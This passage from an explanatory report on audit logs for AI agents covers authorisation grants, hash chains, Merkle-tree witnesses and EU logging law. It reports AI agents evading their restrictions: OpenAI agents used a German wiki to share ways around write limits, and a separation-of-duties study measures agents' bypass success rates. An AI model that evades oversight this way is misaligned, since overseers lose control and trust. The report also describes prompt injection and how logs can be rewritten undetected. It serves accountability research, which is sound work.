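The auditor then works backwards from the gateway's log. Of the 60 entries that only the gateway has, 41 are automatic retries that the harness logged once, and 13 came from an employee who used the agent's account. The remaining six are requests that the harness's log omits. A check that started only from the harness's log would have missed these six, which are the most likely to interest an outsider.

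The matched pairs need checking too. In three of the 9,940, the two logs record different arguments, for example £240 in one and £420 in the other. In total, 17 of the day's more than 10,000 requests need investigating, which one person could manage.

Innocent explanations for leftover entries also need evidence. A retry should repeat the original request's identifier, and the employee's requests should coincide with a login. If the developer can label any leftover entry "staff use" without showing the login, it can always explain away every one. The shop would have to compare the gateway's log with the payment provider's statement to find a refund that bypassed both logs.

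### Whether the log stays complete under load

Entries can also disappear because several programs write to the log at once. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured how often this happened in a system that divides an agent's work among four roles. A planner drafts each action. A policy gate allows it, refuses it or asks a person. An executor runs only what the gate has let through, and an auditor reviews the log on a schedule. Each approval works once, and only for the exact file that the gate examined. The agent can't write to the gate, the policy or the log.

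Jing tested eight versions of the system on 313 cases, all on one Windows computer. With no controls, 98.3% of the workable attempts to get round the rules succeeded. The full design cut this to 30.8%, and adding the operating system's sandbox, which limits what programs can access, cut it to 7.7%. However, the system also refused 11.1% of legitimate tasks. The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Runs against the real one gave a similar overall rate, but different cases succeeded.

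When actions ran one after another, every action in the three fullest versions had log entries for the decision, the execution, the receipt and the closing of the case. With two programs writing at once, the log silently lost 9.66% of its records, rising to 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Jing then added a lock that makes the programs take turns and forces each entry onto the disk. No records were lost in five repetitions at each level, up to eight writers, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

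An operator with 10 million actions a day handles about 116 a second on average, so its programs would nearly always be writing at the same time. If it used an unlocked log and lost records at Jing's two-writer rate, it would lose almost a million records a day. Well-built databases prevent such losses, but an outsider should ask for a test under realistic load rather than accept a demonstration that runs actions one by one.

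Faults in the software that reads the log can hide damage to the log. Jing found that the program skipped malformed lines without reporting them, so the study recommends a separate check that counts them. In another case, a programming error made two kinds of request fail every time, and the system recorded each failure as a refusal, which made it look stricter when it was broken. This is a good reason for the result field to separate errors from refusals.

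Searches also slow down as the log grows. Finding the oldest entry among 50,000 lines took 676 milliseconds, or 228 after Jing rewrote the search. Jing estimates that a deployment making a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 lines within a month or two.

One person ran the study on one machine, and it has not yet been peer reviewed. It also treats the agent as the only adversary, so its "independent" auditor is independent of the agent but not of the operator.

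### What EU law requires

Article 12, one of three articles in the EU AI Act that impose logging duties, requires high-risk systems to be designed to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logged events must help people identify risks, monitor the system once it is in use and supervise its operation. The article prescribes specific log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. It doesn't mention arguments, policy versions or approvals, and it doesn't require tamper evidence or an independent record.

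Article 19 requires providers, which supply the system, to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, which use it. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. A developer that runs its own high-risk agent has both duties. Sharif attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 and recommends twelve months, to leave time for audits and investigations.

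Sharif's August 2026 draft also gives that month as the start of the logging duty, but the EU has since postponed the duty. Zhao gives two dates. December 2027 applies to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and August 2028 applies to systems that form part of regulated products, such as lifts or toys.

The Act covers systems that a company puts into service in the EU for its own use, so keeping an agent in-house does not by itself exempt it. Whether the agent is high-risk depends on its purpose. An internal agent that screens job applicants or evaluates staff would normally be high-risk, but one that writes code, trains models or runs experiments normally would not, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include that work. The Act also exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, as well as most testing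 before release. A developer outside the EU that uses an agent only in its own country is even less likely to be covered, unless people in the EU use the agent's output.

The three articles will therefore not cover most of the agents that work on a developer's own code and models, even though these agents may have the deepest access to its systems. The AIMS draft is little help for those agents because it leaves the retention period to each deployment's security policy.

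### Retention, storage and privacy

Storage is a weak reason to keep core records for only a short time. If an agent system takes 10 million actions a day and each record is 4 kilobytes, the log grows by 40 gigabytes a day, or 7.2 terabytes over 180 days, which would fit on one large hard drive. Writing an entry both before and after every action would double the total to 14.4 terabytes. Full transcripts, at an assumed 200 kilobytes per action, would take up 360 terabytes over the same period without backups, so an operator might reasonably keep them for less time than the core records.

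AWS suggests keeping logs used to fix faults for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. If a developer classifies records of its agents' tool calls as operational, it could delete them before a customer notices any harm.

Privacy is a better reason to limit what a log contains. AWS advises operators to remove personal data before it reaches storage, because otherwise every later use of the log becomes a data protection problem. But personal data is often needed as evidence, as when a customer's email address shows whether the agent wrote to the right person. Credentials are easier to leave out because auditors rarely need them. The IETF draft advises systems to log an access token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself, which an attacker could reuse.

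Hashing other fields gives people less protection when the values are easy to guess, as with an email address or a refund amount. Sharif states that nobody can recover the content from its hash, which holds for a long document, but anyone with a customer list can hash each entry and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this matching, but an auditor then needs the key holder's cooperation.

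A person may also ask an operator to erase their data. Sharif's format replaces the deleted record with a marker that keeps the record's number, time and place in the sequence and gives the reason for the deletion. This is better than an unexplained gap, but a developer could delete an embarrassing entry and claim that someone had asked for its erasure. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should check the markers against the actual requests.

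Splitting the record is probably the most workable arrangement. The operator keeps the core fields for the whole retention period, with keyed hashes in place of names and addresses. It keeps the contents for a shorter time in a separate store that few people can open, and suspends deletion as soon as a complaint or an incident arises. Some harm will still be discovered after the contents are deleted. Sharif's format allows the operator to keep a hash of the full contents after deleting them, so an auditor could use it to check a copy that somebody else had kept, such as the email in the customer's inbox. If no copy survives, the hash shows only that the agent wrote something.

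## Identifying the agent and the person who authorised the action

A company may run many copies of one agent, for different employees and on different versions of a model, so a log entry that names only "the billing agent" may not show which copy acted. To find out who is accountable for an action, an investigator needs several identifiers and evidence that a person authorised it.

### Five identifiers

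In an invented example, an energy supplier uses an agent to close dormant customer accounts. A full record of one closure would identify:

- the model version, such as Model 4.2, which thousands of unrelated agents may share;
- the configured agent, such as Account Closer 3.1, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools and permissions;
- the running instance, such as run 7f31, which is one copy of that agent working on one task;
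- the responsible organisation, here the energy supplier;
- the person on whose behalf the agent acts, here an employee called Moreau.

An investigator needs the instance to find the right transcript, and the supplier needs the model version to tell which other agents share a fault. Records also need to identify the configured agent, which is easy to overlook because the model version seems to cover it. If the supplier removes an approval step, the agent becomes more dangerous while the model version stays the same. Zhao would therefore check the tool definitions and controls in force during the run, as well as the model, before accepting a claim that the deployed agent is the one the firm documented. Zhao's sample records name the configured agent and the user but not the running instance, so two copies working for one user would be hard to tell apart.

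A person's name in a log doesn't prove that the agent had permission. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) describes authority as passing from a person through the operator, the main agent and its sub-agents to a tool. A user may request something that the operator forbids, and the operator may give the agent tools that this user isn't allowed to use. The paper therefore separates authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether the request is allowed. It reviews 89 sources and concludes that few documented deployments reliably let people trace an agent's important actions to a person, limit those actions to what that person delegated, and contest them afterwards.

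### How a grant works

The AIMS draft builds on OAuth, the protocol behind the screens where people choose whether to let an app read their calendar. Suppose Moreau wants the agent to close 2,000 accounts.

1. The agent proves its identity to the authorisation server and asks to close the accounts on a particular list.
2. The server checks that the supplier lets this agent make such requests. It then asks Moreau to sign in and shows her the request on its own page.
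3. Moreau approves. The server logs a grant that names her, the agent, the action, the list and an expiry time. It sends the agent an access token, a piece of data that carries the grant.
4. The agent sends the token to the customer database with each request to close an account.
5. The database checks the server's signature on the token or asks the server whether the token is valid. It also checks that the token has not expired and covers this action on this account. If any check fails, the database refuses the request and logs the refusal.
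6. Otherwise, the database closes the account and logs the account number, the result, the grant's identifier, and the agent and person named in the grant.

An auditor can then pick any closure in the database's log, look up the grant in the server's log, and see who approved it and when, using only entries that the agent did not write.

AIMS also lets an agent obtain a grant on its own behalf, without a person's involvement, which might suit a routine nightly job. Zhao's policy for the March emails doesn't count such grants as approval. The log should show which kind of grant the agent used, because an employee's name on a nightly job would wrongly suggest that the employee had approved it.

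An agent can also use a valid grant for the wrong person's purposes. A customer's message might contain a hidden instruction to close a neighbour's account, and the agent might obey it using Moreau's authority. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. A grant limited to the listed accounts would prevent the closure unless the neighbour's account was on the list. Surapani and colleagues want the check before each action to cover the source of the content that prompted it, as well as who passed authority to whom. A grant log records only who passed authority to whom, so an investigator would need the transcript to find the hidden instruction.

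### Why a click is weaker evidence

Many agents ask "Shall I go ahead?" in their own chat window and log the user's click as approval. The agent's software displays the button, supplies the text next to it and writes the log entry. The click also may not be tied to a specific action. If Moreau clicks "yes" below a summary that mentions 2,000 accounts and the agent closes 2,300, the log entry looks the same as if the agent had closed 2,000. The database never receives the click, so it can't compare it with the agent's request before closing the accounts.

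A grant can be much more specific. The grants for the March emails, for example, had to name the recipient and the attachment. Zhao recommends that the mail gateway check the grant before delivering a message, so the firm can stop an unapproved email as well as detect it afterwards.

But a grant can be as vague as a click about what was authorised. A month-long grant to "manage customer accounts" would cover almost anything the agent did, and AIMS leaves the specificity of the policy up to each deployment.

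### Forty sub-agents on one account

Suppose the energy supplier's agent starts 40 sub-agents and gives each 50 of Moreau's 2,000 accounts. All 40 run on one machine and share the login "svc-billing". By evening, the database has logged 2,037 closures, 37 more than Moreau approved.

The supplier can tell from that log which 37 customers were not on the list, but not who closed their accounts. It cannot tell that 40 sub-agents were running, or rule out that an employee who knew the password closed the accounts. The table shows what the supplier could attribute using the same log if the database also recorded an instance identifier for each request, and then if it recorded grants as well. In the last column, the main agent holds grant G-100 for all 2,000 accounts. Each sub-agent holds a child grant for its own 50, which lists G-100 as its parent.

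| Closures | Shared account only | With instance identifiers | With instance identifiers and parent grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 on Moreau's list | svc-billing | The sub-agent that made each closure | The same sub-agent, within Moreau's approval |
| 29 not on the list | svc-billing | Sub-agent 17 | Sub-agent 17, outside both its own grant and G-100 |
| 5 not on the list | svc-billing | An instance of another agent | The same instance, within a grant that another employee, Okafor, approved |
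| 3 not on the list | svc-billing | No identifier | No identifier and no grant |

Instance identifiers reduce the search from 40 transcripts to one, but without grants, Okafor's five legitimate closures look as suspicious as the 29. The grants show that those five were authorised. They also show a second fault, that the database should have refused sub-agent 17's requests. The last three closures remain unexplained. The old shared password evidently still worked, and the supplier would have to check its login records.

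If the main agent passes its own token to all 40 sub-agents, the log again shows only one actor. The authorisation server should therefore issue a separate grant to each sub-agent, refuse any request for broader permissions than the parent's grant allows, and tie each grant to a cryptographic key that only that sub-agent holds. Sub-agents on the same machine may be able to read one another's keys, so the operator also has to isolate them.

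Surapani and colleagues point out that chains of delegation can split and merge. One sub-agent might work on Moreau's and Okafor's tasks at the same time. If the log lists both employees as the source of every closure, nobody can tell who approved which one. Each request should present only the grant it relies on.

Checking each grant separately can also let the total exceed what the person approved. Suppose Moreau approves refunds of up to £1,000 in total, and each of the 40 sub-agents receives a grant for up to £100. Every refund could pass its check while the total reached £4,000. To prevent this, the server would have to keep a running total for the parent grant. Surapani and colleagues list "aggregation bounds", or limits on what separately permitted steps can add up to, among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation.

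### Identifiers that outsiders can check

Instance numbers and grants work well inside the energy supplier because its database can check them with its own authorisation server. A website that receives a request from an unknown company's agent can't do that. If the request is labelled "run 7f31" and only the developer knows what that refers to, the website's operator has to ask the developer. The developer could answer slowly, refuse, or change its records before answering. Anyone could also put the same label on their own request.

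A digital signature lets the website check part of the identity for itself. For example, OpenAI uses a private key to sign requests from ChatGPT agent, which does tasks for people in its own browser. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists a web address where the agent's public keys are available under a scheme called Web Bot Auth. A website can fetch the matching key and check the signature. If it keeps the request, the signature and a copy of the key, it has evidence of where the request came from that OpenAI would find hard to dispute later.

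The signature shows only that the request came from someone who holds OpenAI's key, not which user gave the instruction or whether that user had authority to give it. Cloudflare classifies the agent's access as "intermediary", meaning that end users can control it. The website's operator could complain about a particular request, but only OpenAI could link it to a run and a person. A practical compromise is to sign the organisation's name together with an instance number that the operator can't interpret. The operator would then know whom to contact, and the developer could find the run.

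The standards behind these methods are at different stages. AIMS is still a draft, and Zhao notes that even its "MUST" requirements create no legal duty. The minimum log fields in AIMS include an authenticated agent identifier and the person or system the agent acts for, if any. The format that Web Bot Auth uses for signing web requests has been a published IETF standard since 2024, and an IETF working group took up Web Bot Auth itself in 2025.

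NIST's work is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. The centre asked for comments on a possible demonstration project and set no requirements. Another NIST document, AI 300-1, was still an initial public draft in September. Zhao points out that this draft covers the documentation of datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. A developer could follow it and identify the model well without documenting the configured agent's tools and approval steps.

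### The German wiki

In May 2026, AI agents began posting on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. The site had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* explains that the agents were working on timed tasks in an environment that was supposed to let them read the internet but not write to it. The agents made roughly 17,000 edits, exchanging answers and ways around their restrictions.

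The site's moderator began deleting pages in June, but the public learned of the activity only on 4 September. That day, Reuters reported on the work of independent researchers who had found the edits in late August. The syndicated account, NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, describes three clues that pointed to OpenAI:

- About half of the users who signed the messages had names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher".
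- Much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. eSecurity Planet gives the share as 98.5% of the suspected edits.
- OpenAI employees had repeatedly visited the site afterwards.

None of these clues would have been enough alone. Anyone can choose a username, and many other companies rent Azure servers. OpenAI's employees might have visited because they had heard about somebody else's agents. Together the clues were strong evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, but they could not show which team had started the agents or what permissions it had given them.

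On the day of the report, OpenAI told Reuters that it could not respond meaningfully to findings it had not seen. The next day it confirmed that the agents were its own, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). Reuters' sources said OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. The researchers thought the company might have found it as early as June, when addresses associated with OpenAI visited the wiki, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026).

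If only OpenAI could look up an identifier, it would have helped the moderator only if OpenAI had chosen to answer. Signed requests would have let the moderator identify the company in June and complain to it directly.

Other researchers then searched for similar activity elsewhere. One of them gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it look for the same odd names and repeated phrases. By 10 September, he and other volunteers believed they had found agent activity on at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Much of this had not been independently confirmed, and although the volunteers could read the posts, they had not linked most of the sites to any company. Their method was also better at finding agents that write like those already found, so it could easily miss a different developer's agents.

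The Wikimedia Foundation, a large organisation with its own security staff, had similar difficulty. Its *OpenAI “rogue” agent activities found on Wikimedia projects* (2026) reported edits to its wikis and millions of automated requests that the foundation believed came from OpenAI's agents. The traffic may have contributed to a partial outage of one of its data services in May, but the foundation published its findings only in October. It complained of the effort needed to attribute the activity, and it still described most of its attributions as beliefs. OpenAI replied that it was working with the foundation to analyse the activity (Khaleej Times, *Wikipedia operator says OpenAI rogue agents made 'potentially malicious' edits*, 2026), so the foundation had to rely partly on the company it was investigating.

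### Privacy, control and agents without identifiers

If every request named the person who authorised it, websites could compare their logs and track that person across the internet, which is a good reason to leave the name out. A website usually needs to know only which organisation is responsible and which instance of the agent made the request. The operator can keep the record that links the instance to the person and reveal it under an agreed procedure, for example after a court order. The instance number should change with every run, because a permanent number would identify a regular user almost as well as a name.

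This arrangement leaves the developer in control of the link, so it could refuse to identify the person, or blame a customer for something its own staff told the agent to do. The developer could reduce this risk by depositing an encrypted copy of the link with an outside party when the run starts. A court could then have the copy opened and compare it with the developer's later answer. The service would cost money and the deposits would be a target for thieves, so depositing copies makes more sense for agents that spend money or change other people's data than for those that only read public pages.

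Identifiers could also give a few companies control over which agents may use the web. If most websites accepted only agents on Cloudflare's list, a student with a home-built agent would need Cloudflare's approval to do what OpenAI's agent can already do. Published keys reduce this danger because each website can check a signature itself and decide whom to admit. Wikipedia's policies already allow bots to edit if their operators disclose them and the community approves, though nobody sought that approval for the OpenAI agents. Small websites may still copy a large company's list to save work, so published keys don't prevent central control.

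The agents that most need to be identified may carry no identification, which is the hardest objection to answer. The agents on DseWiki were not supposed to be writing there, and a scheme that relied on them to identify themselves would probably have failed. A developer can do better by adding the signature where traffic leaves its network, in equipment that the agent can't change. That would cover agents in training and testing as well as finished products. An agent would still be anonymous if it found another way out of the network, or if its operator didn't want anyone to find it.

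Websites should therefore treat an unsigned request as coming from an unknown source, which may well be a person. Blocking all such requests would shut out most human visitors along with the agents. Websites could instead limit how fast unknown visitors may send requests or make changes, which would have constrained the traffic to Wikimedia whoever sent it. Selena Deckelmann, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief product and technology officer, wants AI companies to do more of this work. At a minimum, she argues in Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026), non-profit website owners should be able to identify the companies' systems easily and choose how they interact with them.

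## Making changes to the log detectable

Good fields and identifiers are of little use if the custodian (whoever stores the log) can later change an entry without anyone noticing. When the custodian is the developer, outsiders can't stop it from editing files on its own computers. They can only make sure an edit leaves a mismatch somebody can find. The methods for this are old and need few resources, but the most popular ones don't detect changes made by the custodian.

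### A four-entry hash chain

A cryptographic hash function turns any amount of data into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can be used to identify the data.

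In a hash chain, the logging software computes each entry's hash from the entry's text joined to the hash of the entry before it:

hash(n) = SHA-256( hash(n−1) + text(n) )

In an invented example, an agent that maintains a developer's servers produces four log entries. The hashes are made up and shortened to four characters. Entry 1 has no previous hash, so zeros are used instead.

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Hash |
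|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Opened run 88 | 0000 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 09:02 Copied 40,000 customer records to an outside server | 3fa1 | 8c02 |
| 3 | 09:03 Ran the test suite | 8c02 | d97e |
| 4 | 09:05 Closed run 88 | d97e | 51b6 |

Suppose an employee changes "40,000" to "40" in entry 2. Anyone who recomputes that entry's hash now gets e415, but the log still lists 8c02. The employee can replace 8c02 with e415, but entry 3 still lists 8c02 as its previous hash, so the mismatch moves to entry 3. Deleting entry 2 is also detectable, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1 but list a previous hash that doesn't match entry 1's.

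### Why the custodian can rewrite the chain

The employee can also update the rest of the chain. Putting e415 into entry 3 changes its hash to 77d0, and putting 77d0 into entry 4 changes the final hash to 0a9c. Every link now matches, and the log shows an agent that copied 40 records. This requires no secret information, and an ordinary laptop could probably recompute a chain of several million entries within minutes. To notice the change, someone would need to have saved the old final hash, 51b6, where the employee couldn't reach it.

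Deleting entries from the end is even easier. The employee can delete entry 4 without recomputing anything, because the first three still form a valid chain.

Sharif's proposed log format has two gaps that would let changes go undetected. Each record contains the hash of the record before it, but no record contains the hash of the last one. Somebody could therefore edit the closing record, including its count of entries, without breaking a link. Each run also begins a new chain, so a custodian could delete a whole run and leave every other chain intact. An optional signature on the closing record would expose the edit but not the missing run. A single chain across all runs would at least force the custodian to recompute everything after the deleted run.

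### Why signatures don't help when the custodian holds the key

Anyone can check a digital signature with the public key, but producing one takes the private key. Sharif's draft states that signatures prevent even the system that stores the log from changing records undetectably, which is true if that system has no access to the private key. But a developer that runs the agent, the recorder and the storage has access to every key. It can edit entry 2, recompute the chain and sign the result again with valid signatures. In the case of the March emails, the agent's signed log passed every check, but Zhao points out that an auditor without an outside checkpoint could not rule out a rewritten chain. Keeping the key in tamper-resistant hardware would help only to the extent that the hardware prevents tampering by its owner, the developer.

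Signatures are still useful because they reveal edits by an intruder who can't use the signing key. They also tie the developer to any signed log it has already handed over. If a regulator receives a signed log in March and a different signed version in September, the developer can't easily claim that somebody else wrote one of them.

Some designs, such as *PALA-1 Audit Records* (2026), an individual IETF draft, give each record a hash instead of a signature, so that anyone can check the chain without having a key or reading the records. The draft also separates three questions that vendors tend to conflate: whether a log is consistent with itself, whether it is complete when compared with something held outside it, and whether it existed at a particular time. A hash chain alone is enough to check only the first.

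### Merkle trees

An outsider who holds an old final hash can check a chain against it only by going through all the entries. This is slow for a large log and requires the custodian to hand over a great deal of data to prove one point. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, solved this with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. They also treated the party keeping the log as untrusted from the start, which is the right assumption when the developer keeps the records. Much of the earlier work assumed that the log's keeper was honest until somebody broke in.

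transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the idea with a tree of four records. For the four entries of run 88, it would look like this:

```
                root
              /      \
           P            Q
         /   \        /   \
       L1     L2    L3     L4
       |      |     |      |
    entry 1   2     3   entry 4
```

L1 to L4 are the hashes of the four entries. P is the hash of L1 and L2 joined, Q is the hash of L3 and L4 joined, and the root is the hash of P and Q joined. If somebody edits entry 2, L2, P and the root all change.

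**Inclusion proofs.** Suppose an outsider holds the root and receives entry 2. To prove that the entry is in the log, the custodian sends only L1 and Q. The outsider hashes entry 2 to get L2, combines it with L1 to get P, and combines P with Q. If the result equals the root, entry 2 is in the log exactly as received.

This proof needs two hashes for four entries, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of 1,048,576 (2^20) records therefore needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Crosby and Wallach compared a hash chain with a tree on a log of 80 million events. Proving that a randomly chosen event was in the chain took an average of 40 million hashes, or about 800 megabytes, while their prototype's tree needed about 3 kilobytes.

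**Consistency proofs.** An outsider also needs to know that today's log still contains yesterday's entries. Suppose the outsider kept the root of a four-entry log that has since grown to eight entries. The old root should now be the hash of the left half of the larger tree. The custodian sends the hash of the right half, and the outsider combines it with the old root and compares the result with the new root. If the custodian has edited entry 2, the left half has a different hash, and the custodian could not find a right-half hash that makes the result match the new root. Other log sizes can need a longer proof, but Crosby and Wallach's bound limits it to about 40 hashes for a million records.

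Trees also allow partial disclosure. Crosby and Wallach let the logger attach a label to each event and combine the labels up the tree. In a bank's log, the label on each branch could give the largest payment beneath it. An auditor who wants every payment above £10,000 can then skip any branch with a lower maximum, and can check that the bank left out no large payments. A developer could use the same method to hand over every logged deletion of customer data, and prove that none were missing, without opening the rest of the log. However, the proof depends on correct labels, so a deletion that the software labelled "maintenance" would stay hidden.

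The logging takes little computation. On a single processor core in 2009, the prototype logged 1,750 events a second, or 10,500 when another machine produced the signatures, so signing took most of the time. It could also answer more than 8,000 audit requests a second, according to the slides on the prototype. A developer can avoid most of the signing work by signing only an occasional root.

### What Certificate Transparency adds

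The best-known use of Merkle trees for outside checking is in logs of website certificates. A browser connecting to a bank relies on a certificate to confirm that the server belongs to the bank. Companies called certification authorities issue these certificates, and a careless or hacked authority could issue one to a thief. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs of certificates that let anyone watch the authorities and also check the logs themselves. A bank can search the logs for certificates it never requested.

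The logs issue signed timestamps. According to IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a draft of the same specification, anyone who has seen a timestamp can later request an inclusion proof, and failure to supply one is evidence against the log. An agent's log could issue similar receipts. A customer whose account the agent changed could then compare the receipt with the developer's records months later.

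Two features of the scheme don't carry over easily to agent logs. Certificates are public, while agent logs contain customers' data and the developer's trade secrets. The designers also intended browsers to eventually refuse any certificate missing from the logs, which would force certificate authorities to log every certificate. Nothing comparable forces a developer to log every action its agent takes. For email, a mail gateway would come close if it refused to deliver any message without a receipt from the log.

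IETF's *CLL* (2026), another individual draft, proposes avoiding the privacy problem by keeping the log on the producer's machines and sending out only a checkpoint. It also objects to public logs on the grounds that a producer of thousands of records a day couldn't bear the cost or delay of registering each one with a central service. Privacy is the better argument, since this second objection seems overstated. A 2009 prototype could take in more than a thousand records a second, although it did not have to wait for an outside company to reply.

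### Witnesses and split views

A checkpoint contains the number of entries, the root hash and the custodian's signature. It becomes useful when a witness, an outside party, has a copy. Another draft on the IETF site gives the witness more to do than storage. It checks that each checkpoint is consistent with the log's earlier history, countersigns it, and publishes the countersignature where the log's keeper can't alter it. For a developer's log, the exchange would run as follows:

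1. The developer sends its latest checkpoint and a consistency proof from the previous one.
2. The witness checks the developer's signature, then uses the proof to confirm that the new log contains everything in the old one.
3. If both checks succeed, the witness countersigns the checkpoint and publishes the result. If the proof fails, it refuses and keeps both checkpoints as evidence.

Once a checkpoint covers entry 2, the developer can no longer change "40,000" to "40" without detection. A backdated approval would also be detectable, because an entry dated March would appear after a checkpoint from September.

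A dishonest custodian could also keep two versions of its log and show each to a different reader. The regulator sees the 40,000 copied records, the customer sees 40, and each version grows consistently, so neither reader's proofs fail. They can discover the split only by comparing checkpoints. If both hold signed checkpoints for 12,000 entries with different roots, they can prove the misconduct to anyone. If one has a checkpoint for 12,000 entries and the other for 12,500, they can demand a consistency proof between the two, which the custodian can't produce.

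Crosby and Wallach suggest that readers either share checkpoints with each other or have the custodian publish them somewhere that everyone looks. Neither is necessary if readers accept only checkpoints that a witness has countersigned. The witness countersigns only one line of history, so the custodian can't maintain a second version.

With several witnesses, readers have to require enough countersignatures to keep the custodian from getting two conflicting versions accepted. If there are five witnesses and readers require only two countersignatures, the custodian can get two witnesses to sign one version and two others to sign another. If readers require three, at least one witness would have to sign both versions, and an honest witness would see the conflict and refuse. Requiring four raises the overlap to at least three witnesses, all of whom the custodian would have to corrupt, but the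 process would then halt if two witnesses went offline.

A timestamp service offers less assurance than a witness because it signs a statement that a hash existed at a certain time without checking whether the hash fits the log's earlier history. Dai and colleagues used such a service for the latest row of the ledger they kept outside each harness. The timestamp would expose a rewrite made a week later, but a custodian could have two versions timestamped on the same day and reveal only the one it preferred.

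Someone also has to audit the checkpoints, because storing them with a witness does not by itself expose tampering. Crosby and Wallach stress that a logger that knows nobody will audit a particular checkpoint is free to tamper with the entries it covers. Auditors can check a random sample, since this would soon catch a custodian that tampers regularly.

### The exposed window

Entries written since the last checkpoint have no outside protection. If a developer's agents take 200 actions a second and the developer sends a checkpoint every five minutes, up to

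200 × 300 = 60,000

recent entries can be rewritten unseen. The number falls to zero at each checkpoint and climbs again, so on average 30,000 entries are exposed.

The interval between checkpoints can be shortened without adding much data. The table assumes that each checkpoint and its consistency proof take up 2 kilobytes, which is enough for a log of about a billion entries.

| Interval | Entries exposed, at most | Checkpoints a day | Data sent a day |
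|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 720,000 | 24 | 48 kilobytes |
| 5 minutes | 60,000 | 288 | 576 kilobytes |
| 10 seconds | 2,000 | 8,640 | 17 megabytes |
| 1 second | 200 | 86,400 | 173 megabytes |

Five minutes is probably too short for a manager to learn of an embarrassing action and order a cover-up, but it is ample time for a script, or an agent that has gained access to the log, to change entries. At 200 actions a second, cutting the interval to ten seconds would leave only 2,000 entries exposed, which is worth the 17 megabytes of data a day it requires.

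Sharif's format leaves entries open to rewriting for longer. It produces a summary hash when a run ends and recommends storing the hash in a separate system. Without other checkpoints, every entry can be rewritten until the run ends. An agent that acts once every ten seconds for eight hours would have 2,880 exposed entries by then.

An outage also leaves entries unprotected for longer. If the connection to the witness fails for an hour, 720,000 entries go unprotected, and a custodian with something to hide could cause the outage deliberately. The witness can see that checkpoints stopped arriving but not why. A contract should therefore set a maximum gap between checkpoints and state what happens when the developer exceeds it.

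### Halo-record

halo-record is a free software package that logs an agent's actions in a hash chain and supports an outside witness. PyPI (2026), the public index of Python software, dates version 0.1.1 to 12 June. Its author, Brian Kuan, previously worked at Vanta, which helps companies meet security standards. He aims it at vendors whose customers ask what an agent did with their data.

According to the package's documentation, the software adds the previous record's hash to each record, puts the fields into a standard order and computes a SHA-256 hash of the result. Anyone can repeat the calculation without a key. The vendor can also choose to send a witness the number of records and the latest hash. The documentation states that the contents never leave the vendor's systems, that raw inputs never enter a record and that secrets stay out "by construction". Help Net Security's *Halo-record*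 reports that the software looks for common patterns of secrets and personal data, so any that don't match those patterns could presumably still get into the summary.

The documentation overstates the result by calling it "the audit trail the vendor runs but cannot edit". It also claims that a chain the vendor keeps for itself proves that nobody edited it, then concedes that the vendor could delete a bad day and recompute the chain. The vendor could also edit entries and recompute the chain, a possibility a reader raised in the launch thread, brian_kuan's *Show HN*. Kuan says elsewhere in the thread that the chain leaves the log writable but makes edits detectable, but this is true only if someone outside the vendor has an earlier hash.

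The documentation's claim that a witness makes "completeness" provable has a similar problem. A witness can expose the deletion of a day's records if the vendor had already sent a checkpoint covering that day. But no checkpoint can expose the documentation's other example, a vendor that never writes the record at all.

Using a hash chain instead of a Merkle tree also limits what a witness can do. A witness can't tell from a count and a hash whether the latest checkpoint extends the one before it, and a chain has no short consistency proof. Somebody with the full log has to recompute the chain and compare it with each stored hash. If a vendor switched to a rewritten history halfway through the year, nobody might notice until a customer asked for the file. With a Merkle tree, a witness could refuse the first bad checkpoint.

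The larger difficulty is finding a witness. According to the documentation, a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the customer. Kuan plans to fund the project by hosting a witness himself. He agreed with a commenter in the brian_kuan thread that no well-known organisation was offering the service, and wondered whether an audit firm or a standards body might. Another developer in the thread described a scheme in which the vendor commits to its actions in advance and the customer compares them with what it receives. Kuan replied that this turns every customer into a witness. This scheme seems the most practical start, because each customer already has a reason to distrust the vendor and storing a few hundred short messages a day costs almost nothing.

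Vendors also need a reason to take part. Kuan told Help Net Security that they volunteer "because it closes deals", and that insurers and a standard called AIUC-1 are beginning to call for tamper-evident records. He has an obvious interest in that being true, and he said most current users are engineers and security researchers trying out the package.

### Choosing among the options

| Option | Cost | What outsiders learn | Whom it protects against |
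|---|---|---|---|
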